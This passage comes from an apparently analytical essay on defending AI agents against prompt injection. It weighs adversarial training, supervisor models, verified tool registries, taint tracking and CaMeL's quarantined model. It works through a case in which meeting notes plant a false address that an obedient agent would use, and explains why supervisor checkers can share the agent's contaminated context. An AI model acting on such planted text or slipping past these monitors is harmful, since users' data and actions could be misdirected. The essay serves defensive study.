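Recent results considerably strengthen the case for training. Recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted Gray Swan's attacks much better than their predecessors did, and OpenAI expects further gains from training against GPT-Red. In the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so CaMeL did not measurably improve that model's security. For low-risk work, a company could reasonably prefer a well-trained model to a design that fails more tasks.

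Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as evidence of general robustness, since the benchmark's attacks may have been too weak to beat the model. In OpenAI's tests of the newer GPT-6 Astra, some Gray Swan attacks succeeded despite safeguards.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that developers can ever eliminate prompt injection and advises them to plan for successful attacks. The laboratories' results are consistent with this, because even a low success rate produces many successful attacks when enough agents read the planted text.

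Training a model to rank instructions also does not protect against the false address in the meeting notes. The notes contain no instruction to resist, and a perfectly obedient model would use the address because the user asked it to. Better models may notice inconsistencies, such as an unfamiliar domain name, but some false information looks ordinary. Training is worthwhile because it can make attacks much rarer, but agents still need limits on what they may do with unverified information.

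### The "zero-trust" proposals

*SOK* calls for a "zero-trust" design, in which nothing gains authority just by being in the agent's context. It proposes using verified tool registries, adding a supervisor model and tracking untrusted data through the agent's reasoning.

A verified registry has the same limit as a list of approved packages. It would keep out impostor tools, but *SOK* acknowledges that a manipulated agent can do harm with a genuine tool.

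The supervisor model would examine each proposed call, its arguments and the origin of the prompt before the call runs. This proposal is open to *SOK*'s own criticism of existing checkers, which is that they share the agent's weakness because they read the same contaminated context. Keeping the original documents from the supervisor would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a call's arguments can also contain the attacker's text.

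Tracking untrusted data is the most promising of the three ideas and the hardest to carry out in an ordinary agent. *SOK* proposes labeling outside text as tainted and blocking any attempt to send or save something based on it until a person or a cleaning process has cleared it. This works only if the label stays attached when a model rewrites the text. Suppose the meeting notes say that Bob will take over an account on Friday, and the model later writes that he becomes responsible for the client at the end of the week. The two sentences share almost no words, so AGATE's method of matching fragments would probably miss the connection.

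*SOK* suggests a cryptographic ledger to preserve the record of where data came from. A ledger could prove that the agent read the notes before it wrote the sentence and that nobody has altered the record since, but not whether the sentence came from the notes, another document or the user. Measures of influence might provide a clue, but a program would need a reliable answer to use as a label. *SOK* lists reliable tracking through a model as a subject for future research.

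A program can avoid the question by giving everything a model writes the labels of everything the model has read. This preserves every source, provided the program recorded them all. In an ordinary agent, however, a single untrusted email would taint every later action in the session, which is also a drawback of Zha and Wang's defence.

CaMeL makes this cautious rule more practical by dividing the work into smaller pieces. The quarantined model receives only the meeting notes when it looks for Bob's address, so the address carries the notes' label. The project plan keeps its own label because no model rewrites it. The labels are still imprecise within each piece. A summary of ten emails must carry all ten labels, even if the relevant sentence came from only one.
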